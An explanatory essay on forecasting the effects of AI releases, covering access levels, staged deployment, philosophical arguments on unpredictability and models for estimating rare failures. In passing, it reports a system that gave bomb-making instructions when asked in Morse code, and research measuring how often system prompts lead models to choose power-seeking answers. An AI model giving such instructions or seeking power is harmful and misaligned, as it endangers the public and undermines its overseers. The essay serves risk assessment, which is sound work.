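# Predicting and planning the effects of releasing AI systems

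## What a release decision has to predict

Releasing, or deploying, an AI model means making it available for use by a few partner organisations, paying customers, or anyone who wants to download it. A developer that releases a model expects certain results, for example that people will find it useful for certain work or that a certain mistake will be rare. The developer can check some of these expectations with pre-release evaluations, which test the model's abilities or behaviour. Others depend on what users, rival companies, hospitals, schools and governments do once the model is available.

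*The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities that grew out of a conference with more than 100 participants, notes that AI regulations and company commitments already require risk assessments, and that deployment decisions depend on the results. It describes forecasting AI's effects on society as one of the most central goals of risk assessment, and as very challenging.

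### Forms of release, and who decides

The core of a trained model is its weights, a very large file of numbers. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model and alter it, so the effects of a release depend heavily on whether the weights leave the developer's control.

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sets out six levels of access: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted, cloud-based or API, downloadable, and fully open. (An API lets other companies' software send requests to the model.) At the first four levels, the developer can keep the weights on machines it controls. According to *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), a downloadable model usually comes with its weights and architecture, while a fully open one also comes with its source code, training data and documentation. One model can be released at several levels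 at once. For example, Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion both for download and through a web application, DreamStudio (*Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation*, 2023).

Before any of this, the developer deploys the model internally, where its own staff use it for real work. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, separates research, internal deployment and external deployment. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news account of that document, reports that a model must pass a safety review before moving from one stage to the next. A model in internal deployment can already reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code, and its behaviour at this stage informs the decision about public release. OpenAI also limits some of its strongest capabilities in cyber defence and the life sciences to experts it has vetted.

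In a staged release, a developer widens access in steps, deciding on each step based on what it learned from the previous one. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) describes how a developer might start with trusted partners, go on to a public service, and publish the weights only if it is confident that they pose minimal systemic risk.

The usefulness of the steps depends partly on whether the developer can reverse them. Internal deployment is easy to stop. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described limited staff use of a model trained for long-running tasks. Staff saw new kinds of failure that the existing pre-release evaluations had not caught, so the company paused access and built new evaluations from those failures. The developer of a hosted service can roll back a release, meaning it withdraws a model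 or update and restores an earlier one, because it runs every copy. The governance researcher Toby Shevlane called this sort of arrangement "structured access". *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarises it as allowing the developer to enforce its rules, monitor use and revoke access.

A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot take them back. It can remove the download link, but copies remain, and other people can retrain them to remove the safeguards, as CFG's *Beyond the binary* points out. Rolling back to the old model also has limits, because it doesn't reverse the effects the new one has already had. A patient may already have acted on bad advice, and a rival that rushed out a competing product will probably keep selling it.

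The developer usually decides whether to release a system, within the limits of the law. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025 version), an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and safeguards and makes a recommendation, and then the company's leadership decides. A board committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit behind the company, oversees the process. The committee can halt a release, according to the campaign Not For Private Gain (2026), and the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in court that it had twice formally requested delays. The developer of a downloadable model decides only once, because anyone can then alter the weights and post the result as a new release without needing the developer's approval.

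### Four levels of effect

A deployment effect is anything that happens because of a release, from a single answer to a change in a labour market. It helps to sort these effects into outputs, uses, user outcomes and wider effects. For example, the developer of a general-purpose chatbot may never advertise it for medical questions, but people will still ask it about their symptoms.

A model's outputs are what it writes and, if it can use software tools, what it does. Suppose a woman types that her chest has felt tight since the morning. A developer can test whether the model tells her to get emergency care, and whether it still does so if she writes in Spanish or mentions the tightness only in passing in a message about sleep. The developer can try thousands of such messages before release without involving patients.

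Uses are what people turn to the model for. One person asks at night whether to go to hospital. Others paste in blood test results, prepare questions for a doctor's appointment, ask about a child's rash, or ask which symptoms to report to get a particular prescription. Some of these may be emergent uses, which the developer neither designed for nor expected. Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023) note in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* that real-world use often differs from intended use, and they argue for studying systems where people use them, such as in hospitals.

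User outcomes are what happens to those people afterwards. The woman with the tight chest may reach hospital in time, or she may stay at home because the answer, though accurate, mentioned indigestion first and she stopped reading there. A wrong answer might do no damage if she rings her sister, who is a nurse. Some outcomes take months to show, such as a habit of asking the chatbot instead of a doctor.

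Wider effects fall on third parties and on society. A patient whom the chatbot tells to wait may infect a colleague who has never used it. If millions of people consult it first, emergency departments may see fewer patients who waited too long, or more healthy people whom it has alarmed. Insurers may start sending their members to it. Weidinger and colleagues point out that some effects emerge only at large scale, and that others are too small to detect in individual interactions. For example, a slight shift in how readily people seek care could show up in a country's hospital records even though no single conversation would reveal it.

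The framework of Weidinger and colleagues has three layers (capability, human interaction and systemic impact) and puts uses and user outcomes together in the second. They are kept separate here because a company that hosts a chatbot can see what people ask it but mostly cannot see what they do afterward. The levels also affect one another. For example, a hospital that advises patients to try a chatbot before calling changes how the chatbot is used, and so changes the mix of messages the model has to answer.

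### Direction, size, frequency and kind

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) argues for predicting measurable indicators, such as success or safety, rather than every sentence a model will produce, partly because people use AI to get outputs they could not have produced themselves. Its examples include whether a self-driving car will complete one foggy trip safely, how many hours an AI assistant will save a software company over six months, and how dependent a long-term user will become. Such a prediction can be right in some respects and wrong in others.

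A prediction can get the direction of an effect right, for example that people with worrying symptoms will, on average, seek care sooner than before. It can also get the size right, which is a stronger achievement because hospitals would need to prepare quite differently for patients who come two hours sooner than for patients who come two days sooner. And it can get the frequency right, such as how many emergencies the chatbot misses out of every thousand described to it.

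An average frequency doesn't show whether individual failures can be predicted. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* describes six hypothetical self-driving systems that all score 62.5% on average. One system's results depend mainly on how winding the road is and another's on how thick the fog is, so a passenger can tell in advance when to avoid a trip. For two of the other systems, the failures follow no simple pattern and may follow none at all.

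Frequency also ties the levels together. Let $N$ be the number of people a week who describe a real emergency to the chatbot, $p$ the share of those emergencies that it misses, and $q$ the chance that a person who gets such an answer comes to harm because of it. The expected number of people harmed each week is then

$$N \cdot p \cdot q$$

With invented figures of 50,000 people, 1% and 10%, that makes 50 a week. A similar calculation would give the number of people the chatbot sends to hospital in time, and a release decision has to weigh the two numbers against each other. A pre-release evaluation estimates only $p$, and only for the messages the testers wrote. It doesn't estimate $N$, which depends on use, or $q$, which depends on what happens to users. If four times as many people use the chatbot as the developer expected, the harm is four times as large as predicted, even if the estimate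 of $p$ was perfect.

Predicting which kinds of effect will occur is difficult because the formula has no term for a harm that nobody thought of. Direction, size and frequency are properties of a quantity that someone has already named. Weidinger and colleagues describe a directed evaluation as beginning when somebody selects a target, such as a particular risk, and turns it into something measurable. If nobody selects the target, nobody measures it, and there is no bad result to act on. Open-ended probing helps, but testers can only probe in ways that occur to them. Effects beyond the model's outputs are harder to foresee because other people help create them, and most of those people have not yet used the model or had any reason to respond to it when it is tested. A developer also cannot tell from its list of expected effects how much the list leaves out.

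Song and colleagues mention a system that consistently gave bomb-making instructions when asked in Morse code, which was discovered only after release. This failure is milder than it may appear, because bomb-making instructions are an obvious thing to test for and the testers had missed only a way of asking for them. Whether a developer foresaw a kind of effect therefore depends on how narrowly the kinds are defined. Weidinger and colleagues divide harms into six broad areas, including misinformation and malicious use, and almost any bad effect will fit into one of them after the fact. Predicting the kind of effect is useful only if the prediction is specific enough for the developer to have acted on it. Prediction does get easier once similar systems have been released, since the developer of the second chatbot that answers questions about symptoms can read about the first.

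### The planning view and the open-ended view

On the planning view, a release is a means to a chosen end, and the developer can specify its main effects and check them beforehand. The developer names the benefits and harms that matter, decides what level of risk is acceptable, tests the model, and adds safeguards or holds the model back if the risk is too high. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, largely follows this pattern. If the remaining risk exceeds the acceptable level, the company does not deploy the model without further safeguards. If it approves a model, it records why, including the foreseeable conditions under which the reasons would no longer hold. The method also uses capability thresholds, which are levels of ability, set in advance, at which a developer must add safeguards or withhold the model. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that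 the Astra model had met such a threshold, because with the right tools it could find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Its release therefore required stronger safeguards. The planning view holds that developers can foresee the effects that should decide whether to release a model, and that the remaining surprises will be small or correctable.

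On the open-ended view, nobody can list a release's effects beforehand, because they depend on how other people respond. Users find new purposes for the model, competitors respond to it, institutions rewrite their rules, and each response changes the conditions for the next. A developer can try to notice effects early and stay able to react, by widening access slowly, watching what happens and keeping the means to withdraw it. Song and colleagues compare field tests of AI systems to clinical drug trials, which start small and controlled and then expand to uncover new risks and side effects. Someone who holds the open-ended view can accept that tests predict many things well, such as a chatbot's error rate, and still doubt that anyone listed in advance the effects that turn out to matter most.

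A company can hold both views, each about different risks. In the same framework that sets acceptable levels of risk in advance, OpenAI treats a one-time test of a model's abilities as a lower bound on what may emerge in real use, and judges that monitoring after release deals with influence operations better than evaluations before it. Policymakers face a related choice, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls the "evidence dilemma". Acting early can entrench ineffective measures, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society vulnerable.

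### What each kind of evidence can reach

No single method both covers all four levels and gives numbers before release. The table shows which levels each kind of evidence can cover and where its coverage usually ends.

| Kind of evidence | Levels it can reach | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Philosophical and social argument | All four | Gives reasons to expect order or surprise, without sizes or frequencies |
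| Mathematical models | Any level the modeller writes into the equations | Holds only as far as the assumptions do |
| Pre-release evaluations | Outputs | Mostly leaves out how people respond |
| Controlled experiments | Uses and user outcomes; wider effects in miniature, with groups of people or AI agents | Short periods and tasks that the researchers chose |
| Records of use | Outputs and uses | Seldom shows what happened after the conversation |
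| Forecasts of social effects | User outcomes and wider effects | Covers only quantities that someone thought to ask about |
| Case histories | All four | Comes after the event, with no second world for comparison |

Most of developers' own measurements belong in the row for pre-release evaluations. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) covers fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, adversarial audits and deployment simulation, which replays recent real conversations through an unreleased model. All of these measure how the model behaves. Deployment simulation is closest to real use because its inputs come from actual users, but those users wrote their messages to an older model and cannot react to the new one's replies.

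## Arguments from philosophy and social theory

Philosophers and sociologists were arguing long before the first AI release about why people fail to foresee the results of their actions. Several of their arguments support the open-ended view, but the proposed causes differ: other people's freedom, the planner's own habits, the uses people find for objects, and the fact that knowledge about a technology tends to come late. A developer can address some of these causes but has very little influence over others.

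### Making and acting

The political theorist Hannah Arendt, in *The Human Condition* (1958), divided human activity into labour, work and action. Labour is the endless activity needed to stay alive, such as growing and cooking food. Work, which she also calls making or fabrication, adds durable things to the world. Action is what people do directly with one another, in words and deeds, when they begin something new.

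Arendt treats a definite, predictable end as the mark of making. A carpenter who makes a bed starts with an image of it, which guides the work and serves as the standard for judging the result. The work stops once the bed exists. Making is also reversible in her account, because the carpenter can break up a bad bed and start again.

Action has neither feature. It takes place in what she calls the "web" of human relationships, among people who already have aims of their own. They respond with new actions that affect others, so the consequences never stay between the original parties. For example, a clinic's receptionist might tell a caller to try the symptom chatbot first. The caller recommends it to her neighbours, fewer of them ring, and the clinic's manager cuts the hours of the telephone line, though each of these people could have decided otherwise.

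Arendt thinks that laws and boundaries give some protection against the spread of an action's consequences but none against their unpredictability. She also denies that the problem is a shortage of calculation, remarking that if it were, an electronic computer could foretell the future. A determinist will object that a powerful enough computer could calculate other people's choices too. Arendt's answer depends on her belief that human beings can start something that nothing before it determined, which many philosophers reject. But people deciding whether to release an AI system need only the weaker claim that nobody has the information to work out what millions of people will choose to do next year, whether or not those choices are free.

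She also calls action unpredictable because its full meaning appears only once it is over, and then to historians rather than to the people involved. This may well be true, but it matters less to a developer, who can estimate how many emergencies a chatbot will miss without knowing what historians will make of medical chatbots.

Arendt accuses political thinkers since Plato of trying to escape these difficulties by replacing acting with making. She starts from two Greek verbs for acting, one meaning to begin or lead and the other to carry through. One person began an enterprise and others joined in to finish it. Plato separated the two roles, so that a ruler who knows what to do gives orders and everyone else carries them out. The ruler can then shape a city as a sculptor shapes a statue. Arendt admits that one-man rule can bring stability and productivity, but says the trouble with such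 governments is that they "work too well". Margaret Canovan, in her introduction to Arendt's book, warns that people whom a planner treats as a craftsman treats raw material have no say in what is done with them.

Any developer can choose a milder version of this trade. A company could make the effects of its chatbot far more predictable by accepting only questions from an approved list, or by serving only hospitals that agree to use it in one prescribed way. These limits would work by restricting how other people can respond to the chatbot, so they would also prevent any good uses those people might have found.

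Releasing a product involves both making and action in Arendt's sense. Building the model is roughly making, since the developer has a specification, tests the result against it, and can delete the files. Releasing it is action, because the developer puts the model among people who will respond in their own ways. In these terms, a rollback undoes only the making, and the effects of people's responses remain. Arendt's remarks on trade support the view that release involves both. She says that Adam Smith's need for an "invisible hand" to explain markets shows that a person who enters a market is an acting being as well as a producer.

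Arendt's concept of action doesn't fit AI releases perfectly, because action in her sense reveals who the actor is, and an anonymous software update hardly does that. Bard HAC's *Arendtian Action* (2014), a short commentary from the Hannah Arendt Center at Bard College, mentions a long dispute over whether her categories hold, and Canovan concedes that Arendt neither defined her terms nor argued in the conventional way. But the point about release requires only the observation that the results of some undertakings depend on other people's responses.

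Arendt's remedy for unpredictability is to make promises, which create islands of certainty in an uncertain future. A developer might promise hospitals six months' notice before it withdraws a model, or promise to publish every serious failure it finds. Such promises make only the developer's own conduct more predictable, but that helps everyone who has to plan around it. She warns that promises lose their force when people use them to map out the whole future. A company would make this mistake if it guaranteed that its chatbot would never harm anyone.

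*The Human Condition* presents forgiving as a remedy for irreversibility. Forgiving releases people from the consequences of what they did unknowingly, so that they can change their minds and start again. It does not cover willed evil. Punishment is an alternative, because it can also end something that might otherwise go on without limit. The nearest equivalent of forgiving in a company would be a rule that lets staff report their own mistakes without losing their jobs, which makes early correction more likely. Forgiving cannot heal an injured patient, however. Arendt adds that these remedies work only between people. When technology sets off processes in nature, forgiving cannot undo them. The spread of a pathogen that someone built with a model's help would be such a process.

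### Crowds, and systems smarter than their makers

Arendt accepts that crowds are often predictable even when individuals aren't. She agrees that the laws of statistics are valid for large numbers, and expects people to behave more uniformly as populations grow. But she objects that statisticians treat rare deeds as deviations, when rare deeds are what give a period of history its significance. For a hospital deciding how many nurses to put on the night shift, the average is what matters. But the first person to discover a new use for a chatbot is also a deviation, and if others copy that person, the average changes.

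Some simple statistics show how much copying matters. Suppose that each of $N$ users has a probability $p$ of doing some particular thing, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between any two users' decisions. The expected number who do it is $Np$, and the standard deviation, which measures how far the actual number typically falls from the expected one, is

$$\sqrt{N p (1-p)\,[1 + (N-1)\rho]}$$

If a million users each have a 1% probability of making a given choice, the expected number who make it is 10,000. If they decide independently, the correlation $\rho$ is zero and the standard deviation is about 100, so the forecast is very good. If $\rho$ is only 0.01, the standard deviation rises to about 9,950, nearly as large as the forecast. Adding users doesn't help much, because the standard deviation for a large group grows roughly in proportion to its size.

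A crowd's behavior is easy to predict when its members decide separately, but may be very hard to predict when they copy each other, read the same news story, or rely on one model whose answers all change on the same day. If the forecaster knows the shared cause in advance and accounts for it, less correlation remains between the members' decisions. For example, a developer that knows when school examinations take place can allow for a surge of homework questions.

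Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, attributes the difficulty of prediction to the AI system rather than to the people around it. He offers a proof by contradiction about a superintelligence, meaning a system smarter than any person. If a person could accurately predict its decisions, that person could make the same decisions and so would be as smart as the system. This contradicts the definition, so nobody can accurately predict its decisions.

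Even if every step is right, the proof rules out only precise and consistent prediction of the system's specific actions. Someone might still predict most of them. A weak chess player can't foresee every move of a strong program, but can be fairly sure that if its queen is taken, it will recapture when it safely can. The step from predicting the system to being as smart as the system is also doubtful, because it assumes that the prediction comes from the person's own reasoning. A developer can instead run a copy of the system on the same input and see what it does, as in pre-release evaluations.

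Yampolskiy also appeals to results from computer science. According to Rice's theorem, no computational method can decide, for every program, whether it will show a given non-trivial behaviour. This rules out a general method for all possible programs, but it doesn't prevent anyone from establishing facts about a particular one. He also cites Stephen Wolfram's idea of computational irreducibility, which is that nobody can predict the complex behaviour of some programs without running them. But he reports that the physicists Israeli and Goldenfeld found irreducible processes that became predictable when described more coarsely, without the small-scale details.

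Yampolskiy acknowledges that unpredictability does not make "better-than-random statistical analysis" impossible, and that people can typically predict a system's overall behaviour without knowing the intermediate steps. For example, the makers of the chess computer Deep Blue knew that it would try to win, but not which moves it would play. He also quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who argued that people could predict a good deal about a world run by superintelligence from the values its creators give it, and Michael Nielsen, who argued that the laws of physics would rule out some futures.

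A developer might therefore be able to estimate how many of a much smarter medical system's patients will recover, without being able to say what advice it would give a certain patient. This is harder than the chess case. Chess has a fixed goal, but Yampolskiy points out that people may know a real system's goal only vaguely, as in "make the world better". Estimates of average results are also less reassuring where one decision could do irreparable harm. He concludes that perfectly safe AI is impossible but safer AI is possible, which seems about right on the evidence he gives.

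The proof doesn't cover how society responds to a release. If a company published a fixed list of medical answers, anyone could predict the list's outputs perfectly by reading it, but patients and insurers could still react in ways nobody expected.

### Why planners miss things

Some unexpected effects of an action come from the person who planned it. In *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action* (1936), the sociologist Robert Merton asked why deliberate actions have results that the people who took them did not expect. He noted that such results need not be bad, and described five sources of them.

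The first source of unanticipated consequences that Merton lists is ignorance. Sometimes the knowledge doesn't exist, or the same action leads to different results on different occasions. He adds that finding things out takes time and energy that people need for other purposes, so it can be sensible to act on incomplete knowledge. The second source is error, such as habitually assuming that what worked last time will work again. A developer makes this error if it reuses last year's tests on a much more capable model.

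Merton calls another source of unanticipated consequences the "imperious immediacy of interest", in which someone wants the immediate result so much that they don't consider later ones. A company that rushes out a model to beat a rival's launch may be in this position. Basic values can have a similar effect, because people who believe an action is simply right may not ask what it will lead to. Merton's example is the Protestant ethic, in which hard work and self-denial produced wealth, which then weakened the self-denial. A developer who publishes a model's weights purely on the principle that knowledge should be free is reasoning in the same way.

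Merton's last source of unanticipated consequences is the prediction itself. Marx predicted that wealth would become more concentrated and the masses more miserable. Merton argues that socialist agitation based on this prediction helped workers to organise, which slowed the process Marx had described. Similarly, if a developer warns that students will use its model to cheat, schools may switch to handwritten examinations. The warning is then useful even though there is less cheating than the developer predicted. A prediction can also help to make itself true. In a 1948 essay on the self-fulfilling prophecy, Merton described a sound bank that fails because its depositors believe a rumour that it is failing.

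Merton's list gives the open-ended view only limited support. Some of the ignorance can't be reduced, but the rest can. A more careful planner could avoid many of the errors and look beyond the launch date or a cherished principle. Forecasters can even manage self-defeating predictions to some extent, if they have a reasonable idea of how people will react to the forecast.

The distinction between "unanticipated" and "unintended" effects also matters. The political scientist Frank de Zwart argued in 2015 that using the words interchangeably, as people often do, hides a large and important class of effects that nobody wants but decision-makers expect. For example, a developer may know that some users will trust its chatbot and stay at home when they should go to hospital. If it releases the chatbot anyway, it doesn't intend this harm but has accepted it for the sake of the benefits. Other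 effects are unanticipated but foreseeable. Perhaps nobody at the company considered that some patients stop reading after the first line of an answer, though an emergency nurse could have told them.

*The Conscience Fallacy* (Singhal, 2026) cites an engineering precedent, the international safety guide ISO/IEC Guide 51, under which designers are expected to anticipate "reasonably foreseeable misuse" arising from predictable human behaviour. Failing to think of such misuse therefore doesn't by itself free a designer from responsibility.

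Singhal's larger complaint is that saying a model has "gone rogue" presents a gap in human judgment as something the machine did. People chose the training data, ranked the outputs, wrote the model's guiding principles and set the thresholds for testing it, he argues, and the failure reveals a situation they did not foresee. He draws on the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's "problem of many hands", the difficulty of locating responsibility when many people contribute to a result. Calling an effect unpredictable can hide negligence in the same way. It is better to ask what the developer could have found out before release and how much effort that would have taken. The developer was careless if an afternoon with a nurse would have revealed the problem.

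Singhal also cites the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in complex ways and affect one another quickly. A developer that accepts this argument knows that something will go wrong, though not what. It may therefore be at fault for having no way to shut the system down, even if it isn't to blame for failing to predict the particular accident.

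### The designer fallacy

The philosopher of technology Don Ihde gave the name "designer fallacy" to the belief that a designer can build a technology's purposes and uses into it. He modelled the term on the "intentional fallacy" in literary criticism, the belief that an author's intentions settle what a text means. Just as readers can find meanings the author never intended, users in different settings can give the same object different stable uses, a property Ihde calls multistability. For example, inventors built some of the earliest typewriters so that blind people could write, but typewriters later became standard office equipment.

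Design still limits how people can use a product. A developer that prevents its chatbot from sending email, for example, rules out a whole class of uses. But according to Ihde's argument, a developer can't infer what people will do with a product from what it is for. To predict use, the developer can instead watch how people use similar products, and records of emergent uses exist for many released models.

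Makers of general-purpose chatbots hardly specify a purpose for them, but they can still commit the fallacy through their disclaimers. A company that writes "not for medical advice" at the bottom of the screen has stated how it intends the chatbot to be used. If it then leaves medical harms out of its risk assessment, it is treating that intention as a forecast of how people will use it.

### The Collingridge dilemma

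In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge argued that a technology is easy to change early in its life, when nobody yet knows what needs changing. By the time the harm is obvious, so many other things depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. He gave the example of an early British royal commission on the motor car, which considered the most serious problem to be the dust that cars threw up from untarred roads. People could already see the dust, but few could have predicted with any confidence how cars would affect cities.

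*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, explains that little is known early on about a new technology's effects because the technology is still changing, and its effects become evident only as people turn it into products, deploy it, use it at scale and build it into social and economic life. If that is right, much of the missing knowledge doesn't exist yet, and a developer can't get it through more thorough testing.

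The symptom chatbot illustrates the second half of the dilemma. A hospital that dislikes the chatbot in its first month can stop recommending it. Five years later, the hospital may have closed its telephone advice line, the nurses who ran the line may have found other jobs, and patients may have lost the habit of calling. The developer can still switch off the chatbot, but patients would have nothing to use in its place.

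Collingridge's remedy was to prefer decisions that are easy to correct. A decision is easy to correct if people can discover and fix a mistake quickly and cheaply, and if the mistake does little damage in the meantime. He also recommended keeping a range of alternatives available. This advice favours hosting a model over publishing its weights, at least at first. It would also favour keeping the telephone line open for a few years, although that is the hospital's decision rather than the developer's.

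People who cite Collingridge's dilemma often leave out his remedy. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, found that writers on responsible innovation often cite his work without engaging with it deeply. Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues (2025), in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights*, do mention that he thought the dilemma could be overcome. They see the EU AI Act's regulatory sandboxes as one way to overcome it. In a sandbox, developers test a system under official supervision before it goes on sale, and the authorities can halt the test if serious risks appear.

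The remedy has drawbacks. A hospital that keeps two systems running has to pay for both. Some benefits also depend on commitment, and few hospitals will retrain their staff around a service that may be withdrawn next month. And the remedy works best for mistakes that show up quickly. If a chatbot slowly makes people worse at judging their own symptoms, discovering the problem will be slow and expensive, even if the chatbot is easy to switch off.

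Evidence from aviation also suggests that people can correct even an entrenched technology. Eguiluz and colleagues put the risk of a fatal crash per flight in the United States and Canada at 1 in 25,000 for 1959, and at about 1 in 29 million for the United States and the EU in recent years. They attribute much of the improvement to regulation. Airlines were already an established industry in 1959, yet they became more than a thousand times safer afterwards. This was easier because plane crashes are obvious and investigators can usually find their causes. Many of the effects of a chatbot would be much harder to see. When a harm is discovered only through its victims, many people can be hurt first, as in the same paper's example of thalidomide, a drug that left more than 10,000 babies with severe abnormalities. The scandal led the United States to require rigorous clinical trials.

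A defender of planning could reply that planners, like insurers, work with probabilities and have never needed certainty. Collingridge thought that decisions about new technology are usually made in ignorance, where nobody can list the possible outcomes, let alone give each a probability. But a planner can estimate the probability of some surprise without knowing what it will be. Suppose that a company had to roll back three of its last ten releases within a month. It can't predict what will go wrong with the eleventh, but it can put the chance of trouble at perhaps a third, keep the old version running, and have engineers on call. The two approaches largely agree here, and planners can also use mathematical models to estimate when it is worth waiting for more information. Ten releases provide almost no evidence, though, about a disaster that happens once in a thousand releases, so the planner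 has to rely on an understanding of how it could come about.

### Release as an experiment on society

If developers can learn some things only by releasing a model, every release is partly an experiment. Wolfgang Krohn and Johannes Weyer made this argument about technology in general in *Society as a Laboratory* (1994). Researchers cannot reproduce some conditions in a laboratory, so they learn how a technology behaves under those conditions by putting it to use. The public carries the risks of this research and may not know that it is part of an experiment.

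In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2016), the philosopher Ibo van de Poel doubts that anyone can judge a new technology by predicting its effects on society, because too much is unknown. He proposes instead judging its introduction by standards like those that medical ethics applies to experiments on people. His sixteen conditions cover avoiding harm, doing good, respecting autonomy and treating people fairly. One condition is that there is no other reasonable way to gain the same knowledge. This partly answers the worry about negligence, since a developer that could have found a fault through ordinary testing has no excuse for finding it by exposing the public to it.

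Several of the other conditions favour hosted models over downloadable ones.

| Condition for an acceptable experiment | Hosted chatbot | Downloadable weights |
|---|---|---|
| Someone monitors the risks | The developer can see conversations, though rarely what happened afterwards | The developer sees very little |
| Someone can adapt or stop the experiment | The developer can change the model or roll it back | Nobody can recall the copies |
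| The experiment grows in deliberate steps | The developer can add users gradually | Anyone can take a copy from the first day |
| Subjects can withdraw | Users can leave, but other people whom the chatbot affects can't | The same, and users may not know which model a service runs on |
| Someone reverses the harm or compensates for it | Victims know which company to approach | Victims may not be able to find out who altered the model |

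The table alone is not enough to reject downloadable weights, because van de Poel also asks whether the experiment is likely to benefit society and whether it distributes hazards and benefits fairly. Publishing the weights may be fairer, because it helps people whom no company would have chosen to serve. The framework has no formula for weighing the conditions against each other, so reasonable people could apply it to the same release and disagree.

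A further objection is that the word "experiment" makes many releases sound more rigorous than they are. In a clinical trial, researchers decide beforehand what they will measure, and they usually have a comparison group. A company that releases a chatbot and watches only its subscriber numbers exposes people to risk without learning much about that risk. To meet Van de Poel's conditions, such a company would need to, among other things, monitor the release and decide clearly who is responsible for stopping it.

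The conditions on consent are the hardest to meet. Van de Poel wants the subjects of an experiment to know about it and have some influence over it, and a democratically legitimate body to approve it. A user who accepts the terms of service has consented in a thin sense, but the patients who lose the clinic's telephone line haven't consented at all. The developer couldn't have asked them, because nobody knew before the release who they would be. Approval by a public body is meant to substitute for the consent of such people, but the developer usually still makes the decision itself.

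## Mathematical models of testing, feedback and waiting

Planners and their critics disagree partly about quantities, such as how many tests a developer needs or how much benefit it should give up to learn more before a release. Mathematical models can give exact answers to such questions if their assumptions hold, so the assumptions usually deserve more attention than the algebra.

### Failures too rare for the tests

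Suppose that a symptom chatbot gives a dangerous answer to one message in every ten million, and that its developer tries a million test messages before release. If every message has the same chance $p$ of producing the failure, independently of the others, the chance that $n$ tests will show at least one failure is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

Suppose an AI system gives a dangerous answer to one in 10 million messages, and its developer tests it on one million. The developer has about a 9.5% chance of seeing the failure, so they will most likely see nothing wrong. If users then send a billion messages, they will get about 100 dangerous answers. To have a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once, the developer would need about 30 million tests.

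The developer doesn't know $p$ and has to infer what it could be from the test results. When $n$ tests produce no failures, one standard method is to find the failure rate at which that result would have had only a 5% chance. Solving $(1-p)^n = 0.05$ gives $p \approx 3/n$, so a million tests without a failure give a 95% upper bound of about three failures per million messages. At that rate, a billion messages would produce about 3,000 failures. The million tests rule out common failures, because a model that failed once in 10,000 messages would have almost no chance of passing them all.

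This arithmetic assumes that the test messages are drawn independently and at random from what users will send, and that the grader detects every failure. A million rewordings of a thousand questions contain much less information than a million separate questions. Testers who search for difficult messages can find a rare failure far sooner, but their failure count no longer estimates the rate in ordinary use.

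Deployment simulation comes closer to meeting the sampling assumption because it uses real conversations, and OpenAI can check its estimates against real traffic after release. However, according to *OpenAI's Deployment Simulation Extends Pre-Deployment Risk Assessment to Agentic Coding* (2026), the method cannot measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure slightly rarer than that would still happen nearly 5,000 times in a billion messages.

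### Extrapolating from small samples

Two messages may both get a safe answer in a pass-or-fail test, even though one would produce a dangerous answer once in a hundred attempts and the other once in a trillion. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of them at the AI company Anthropic, use this difference in probability to predict failures that have not yet appeared in any test.

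A test query's elicitation probability is the chance that the model's answer to it will show the unwanted behaviour. Researchers can estimate this by asking the same question many times, or they can use the probability that the model assigns to one particular dangerous answer, which takes less computation. Most of the risk usually comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities, so researchers study how the maximum grows as the number of queries increases.

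They first convert each elicitation probability $p$ into a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, implies that under fairly general conditions the highest scores in a large sample follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the pattern called Gumbel. If $Q(n)$ is the score that only one query in $n$ exceeds, then for large $n$

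$$\log \frac{1}{n} = a\,Q(n) + b$$

for some constants $a$ and $b$. This is a straight line, so they fit it to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it.

Suppose, as an invented example, that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above $10^{-6}$, and one in 1,000 has one above $10^{-4}$. Multiplying the number of queries by ten therefore shrinks the size of the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4. If the straight line continues, it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase, to about 2.67 and then 1.78. The worst query in 100,000 would then produce the failure about 1.7% of the time, or one time in 60, compared with about one time in 10,000 for the worst query in a test of 1,000.

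Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they forecast the worst query among 90,000 from a sample of 900, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across their tests of the worst query, their forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. A forecast that is too low gives a developer false confidence. In a separate experiment, they forecast how often various system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to a model) would lead a model to choose power-seeking answers to multiple-choice questions. These forecasts were also fairly accurate, though a model may behave differently without a list of answers to choose from.

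A factor of ten is a large error for a hospital planning its staffing, but it may be good enough to tell a developer whether a failure will happen about once a year or several times a day. The method also allows for many small risks adding up. If the queries have elicitation probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$, the chance of at least one failure is

$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

This probability can be close to 1 even when no single query is dangerous. If all the $p_i$ are equal, the expression reduces to the formula for rare failures above.

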